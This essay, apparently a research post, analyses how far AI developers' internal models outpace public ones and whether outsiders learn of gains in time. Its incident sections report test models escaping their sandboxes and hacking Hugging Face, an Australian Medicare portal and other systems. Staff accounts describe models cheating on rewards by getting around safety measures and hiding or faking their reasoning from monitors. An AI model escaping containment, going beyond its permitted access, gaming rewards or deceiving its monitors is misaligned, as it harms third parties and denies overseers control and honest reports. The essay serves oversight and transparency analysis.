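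Whether a company sells access to a model or keeps it for its own research depends partly on which use of its chips is worth more. If a customer would pay $10 for an hour of a chip's time and the company's own research would gain $5 from it, selling makes sense. If a better model raises the research value to $50 but the customer's price to only $20, the company gains more by using the chip for research. Because better models are also worth more to customers, automated research favours keeping models internal only if a model's research value rises faster than its price.

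Companies don't yet appear to be withholding models for competitive gain. Three of them released strong new models in November 2026, and safety concerns and scarce chips can explain why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview. So far, faster progress is a better-supported cause of a wider gap than deliberate withholding.

### Rivals and the spread of ideas

Close rivals can limit the gap for the public even if the leader releases nothing, but only if they release their own models promptly. In the earlier example, a rival three months behind the leader that released its best model immediately would keep the gap to about 12.7 points after a year. If the rival took three months to release its models, the gap would return to 21.6 points. Rivals have the same reasons as the leader to withhold a model that is good at research.

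Faster progress can also turn the same lead in months into a much larger lead in ability. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, not much longer than the few months Amodei describes between leading US companies today. A three-month lead amounts to less than 4 points if models improve by 15 points a year, but 15 points if they improve by 60 points a year.

People disagree about whether rivals would keep up. One reader who commented on *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* doubts that a company could have an intelligence explosion alone, because the results would be so valuable that many others would be trying to do the same. Rivals copied the main ideas behind o1 within months, but only after OpenAI released it.

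When a developer doesn't release a model, rivals have to rely on departing staff, rumours, theft or their own discoveries to get the ideas behind it. If a new generation of models came every month, an idea that took four months to spread would arrive four generations late. Automated research could also mean that fewer people need to know an idea, leaving fewer who could take it to a competitor.

Ideas can also spread to rivals without reaching the public, as the design of the American plutonium bomb did. A company that learned a leading rival's secret method might use it on its own internal models without disclosing it. The rival's lead would shrink, but the gap between internal and public models could keep growing at both companies.

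### Observations that would count against each side

Several of these disagreements concern things that developers could measure.

| Quantity | Would count against a widening gap | Would count against the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of internal progress | Returns to its pre-2026 level while staff use better models | Keeps rising while computing power grows no faster |
| Research effort gained per ECI point | Stays well below 15% as models improve | Exceeds 15% in a controlled test |
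| Length of research tasks that AI completes alone | Stays near 15 minutes over several generations | Grows to days or weeks |
| Release interval | Shrinks as progress speeds up | Grows even when safeguards are ready and customers are waiting |
| Rivals' public models | Match the leader's internal models within weeks | Fall further behind in ability |

The first row could be misleading in early 2027, because a few slower months at Anthropic could result from its pretraining delay rather than diminishing returns. A long release interval is also ambiguous if the model has dangerous abilities.

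The companies hold most of this evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both. The most direct test would be a randomised trial in which some researchers use the newest model and others use the previous one.

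## Whether warnings reach outsiders in time

Automated AI research worries outsiders most if it could carry a developer past a decisive point before anyone else noticed. The argument that this could happen has three premises:

1. A decisive gain in capability could fit inside a single release interval. A gain is decisive if rivals can no longer catch up afterwards, or if governments can no longer restrain the developer.
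2. The gain would happen inside the company, in models that only its staff can use.
3. Nothing visible from outside would reveal the gain before the next release.

If all three are true, the public and governments get no warning.

Nobody has shown that a decisive gain could come so quickly. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 28.5 AECI points a year, the 15-week wait for Mythos-level ability corresponds to about 8 points. That is a large improvement, but a rival a few months behind would reach the same level in that time. A single skill can improve much more, as hacking did between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so a dangerous gain in one field can happen within one release interval, even if a decisive gain can't.

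The assumption that the gain would happen inside the company is much safer, because developers train and test models on computers they control. They also tend to run internal models with fewer restrictions. Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, say developers have often not deployed safeguards internally. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argued in April that AI companies were becoming less transparent as their models grew more powerful, and that the US federal government required no transparency from them.

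In 2026, outsiders learned about several unreleased models from what those models did to other people's computers, and about others from worried staff. This contradicts the premise that nothing would be visible to outsiders.

### Incidents with internal and test-stage models

Most of the models in the incidents below were in testing when they gained access to systems they weren't supposed to use.

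| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Victim or government knew | Public knew | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | from April 2026 | to be checked | to be checked | 30 July | An internal model, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Unauthorised internet access (OpenAI) | by 26 May | late May | no known notice | 5 August | Models in testing |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | late September | An internal model |
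| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | the attack within days, OpenAI's role on 20 July | the attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | An internal research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | probably 19 July | no outside victim | 26 August | At least one unreleased relative of Astra |

The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already releasing, and a more capable "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. According to Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, the prototype did most of the hacking.

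Hugging Face itself noticed the attack. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken in. The company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack, though it had already notified law enforcement, according to SecurityBrief UK.

At first, OpenAI also didn't know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert. On 20 July, four days after the public learned of the attack, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. It informed Hugging Face that day and the public the next, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’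 over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI later accepted that it could have acted earlier on these signals.

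OpenAI may also have been lucky to get the alert on 19 July. Sabin reports that OpenAI's agents broke into some of the company's internal systems on the same day. The alert concerned unusual activity involving identities and access, so this second break-in may have triggered it. If so, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face only because its agents had also broken into its own systems.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

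The delay was much longer when the victim didn't notice. During a test, an internal OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine when it ran into blocks on an Australian government website with Medicare statistics. It got around the blocks and read public and non-public files. The files contained aggregate statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

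OpenAI sent an email about the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened by the Australian government's count. That count starts on 18 June, the date in the United States, but it was already 19 June in Australia, so the delay was 83 days in Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the interval from documents released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through "billions" of past test and training runs. Up to 55 of the 84 days therefore passed before the company knew, and at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia.

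OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email went to a public mailbox for security tips that staff checked once a day. They read it on 11 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived. The public found out later that month, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, speaking in New York, announced the breach.

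On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six example cases that didn't include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". OpenAI has a good reason to delay public notice in such cases, since an announcement could help attackers use a flaw before the victim has fixed it. But the victim needs to know about the flaw to fix it, so this reason doesn't justify waiting a month to write to the agency.

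### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, in some cases as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 may also have been unreleased when it broke in, because its limited release didn't begin until 9 June. Anthropic had given the models internet access by mistake, according to Axios, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed environment.

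Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, and in the following weeks Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that one company's admission encouraged the others to check their own tests or publish what they already knew. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the public might have learned of the other cases later.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI's disclosures were late because the company sometimes didn't detect the behaviour for a while and sometimes chose not to disclose it immediately. Both causes applied in the Medicare case. Reporting laws can shorten only the second kind of delay, because a developer can't report behaviour it hasn't detected.

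### Warnings from staff

Staff can warn outsiders about a model that has never interacted with another company's systems. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They called for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Fortune (2026). By August, Axios reported that the companies themselves had also signed a letter of that name.

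The letter shows that many people with some inside knowledge were worried about the pace. It is weaker evidence about the size of the capability gap, because the signatories may have been worried about models they expected to build, not ones they already had, and because not everyone at a frontier developer can use its newest model.

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. PBS reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The posts were about danger in general and didn't describe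 an unreleased model.

The most direct staff warning about unreleased models came on 24 November. In *Scoop*, an Axios report based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, Mills (2026) wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. The sources described rapid advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests.

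They worried most about two problems. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model finds more ways to earn rewards by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The most advanced models also sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If a model can do this reliably, its developer may not know about some of its abilities, and staff would then be unable to warn the public about them.

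The report contains no test scores, so "far more powerful" is hard to interpret. For OpenAI, the description fits the company's pretraining figures, in which the next internal model did better than GPT-6.2. For Anthropic, it is harder to reconcile with Mowshowitz's view that Model 4, from METR's report, was close to the released Fable 5.2. Anthropic may have finished a stronger model since METR's visit. The sources may also have been thinking mainly of mathematics, where unreleased models had just produced their most striking results.

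### The debate about keeping models internal

Mills reports that people inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Under one proposal, a developer would keep its best model to itself and sell products that draw on it for business, science or mathematics.

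Such products would give customers some of the benefit, but the underlying model would never be released. Outsiders could test the products but not what the model could do without the products' limits. The gap could also grow unnoticed more easily, because a general release is currently when anyone can check a developer's claims.

Anthropic told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson also said the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and pointed to its pretraining delay. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had argued that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report.

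OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither company announced a general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released two GPT-6.2 models a week before the report, and had begun adding a version of one of them to ChatGPT the day before. These releases show that the companies were still putting out new models during the debate, but they don't contradict the staff, who were concerned about other, stronger models.

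Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. The companies' replies, as reported, don't directly address these fears. A promise to slow down when necessary depends on the judgement of the same executives.

### The suspicion of marketing

Some readers treat these warnings as advertising, because a developer benefits if people believe its secret models are very powerful. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) notes that the Axios report came days after Anthropic's stock market debut, while both companies were asking rivals to accept shared limits. It also reports the claim that scares about rogue AI protect a trillion-dollar industry from competitors. David Sacks has similarly accused Anthropic's allies of wanting the government to control all models and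 chips.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to restrain the whole field. Limits on everyone could protect the companies that are already ahead, so the concern about competition is reasonable. But a company that wants limits for commercial reasons can still be right about the danger, so we can't tell from its motive whether its internal models are as strong as its staff claim.

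Other critics question the people giving the warnings. The Daily Wire doubts that Coxon could be much of a whistleblower after at most five months at Anthropic in what it calls an entry-level job. But he had also spent about three years at OpenAI, so he had seen two frontier developers from the inside. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Resigning in protest would be an odd way to promote an employer, which is better evidence than his denial, since a marketer would also deny it.

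Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has called fears about unsafe models a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. He also said that the labs would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe. Huang sells chips to these labs, so he has a commercial interest in playing down the fears that sceptics say developers have a commercial interest in exaggerating.

The Axios report was poor publicity in some ways. Its sources accused executives of neglecting safety, and on the day it came out Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fall may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors weren't treating the news as a reason to buy.

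GPT-2 is the usual example of a false alarm. When OpenAI withheld the full model because people might misuse it, many researchers accused the company of hype. The model caused no obvious disaster when it was eventually released, and it was very weak by today's standards. This is a good reason to doubt a developer's predictions of harm. But OpenAI did have a better model than the public, so its announcement was an accurate sign of a capability gap even if it exaggerated the danger.

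The incidents are the hardest to explain as marketing. Hugging Face, an OpenAI partner, discovered the attack on its servers without OpenAI's help, and METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. Alabama's attorney general also subpoenaed OpenAI, and companies don't usually seek publicity that exposes them to legal investigation.

### A porous gap with slow leaks

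These signals count against the premise that outsiders would see nothing. Without them, outsiders might never have heard of OpenAI's research prototype, which had no planned release date. After the attack, they knew that it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and that it could get into a well-defended company's systems.

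Governments have also had warnings about capability before anything went wrong. On 29 March 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials that Mythos would make large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic had started using the model internally 33 days earlier and gave it a limited release nine days after the report. The three-premise argument assumes that nobody would get this kind of warning.

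Anthropic's warning depended on the company's willingness to give it, and OpenAI's disclosure to an Australian agency depended on OpenAI's decision to search its old records and write to the agency. The Hugging Face attack came to light quickly because the victim was a technology company with its own AI tools for investigating intrusions, whereas the Australian agency missed a breach of its website. An attack might still be secret if the victim was less capable and the developer didn't search its old records.

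Whether a delay matters depends on how fast models improve. At 28.5 points a year, a developer gains less than 1 point in the ten days between the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's public admission, and about 6.6 points in the 84 days before Australia heard. If the pace rose to 60 points a year, as in the earlier example of accelerating research, the developer would gain about 14 points in 84 days. Given the 15-week wait for a model of Mythos Preview's class, a warning after 84 days would reach outsiders only three weeks before they learned from the release anyway.

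Incidents also reveal only models that break rules and can reach the outside world, mostly ones with strong hacking skills. If a model stayed within its permissions and doubled the speed of its developer's research, there would be no victims to report it. Incidents should become rarer as developers improve their monitoring and isolate their tests better. That is good for safety, but it would remove one of the ways the public has learned about internal models.

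Staff warnings don't have that bias, because researchers can see capability gains that harm nobody, but the warnings are vague. Confidentiality and the fear of helping rivals discourage staff from publishing scores, so a reader of the Axios report learns that the gap is large but not whether it amounts to three months of progress or a year. An official who wanted to act on the report would first have to ask the companies for evidence.

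Even a clear warning takes time to have an effect. Albanese's government set up a taskforce after the Medicare breach and plans AI safety legislation in 2027, at least six months after the breach. In the United States, Representative Greg Casar said in response to the Axios report that Americans should hear directly from the worried employees. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year.
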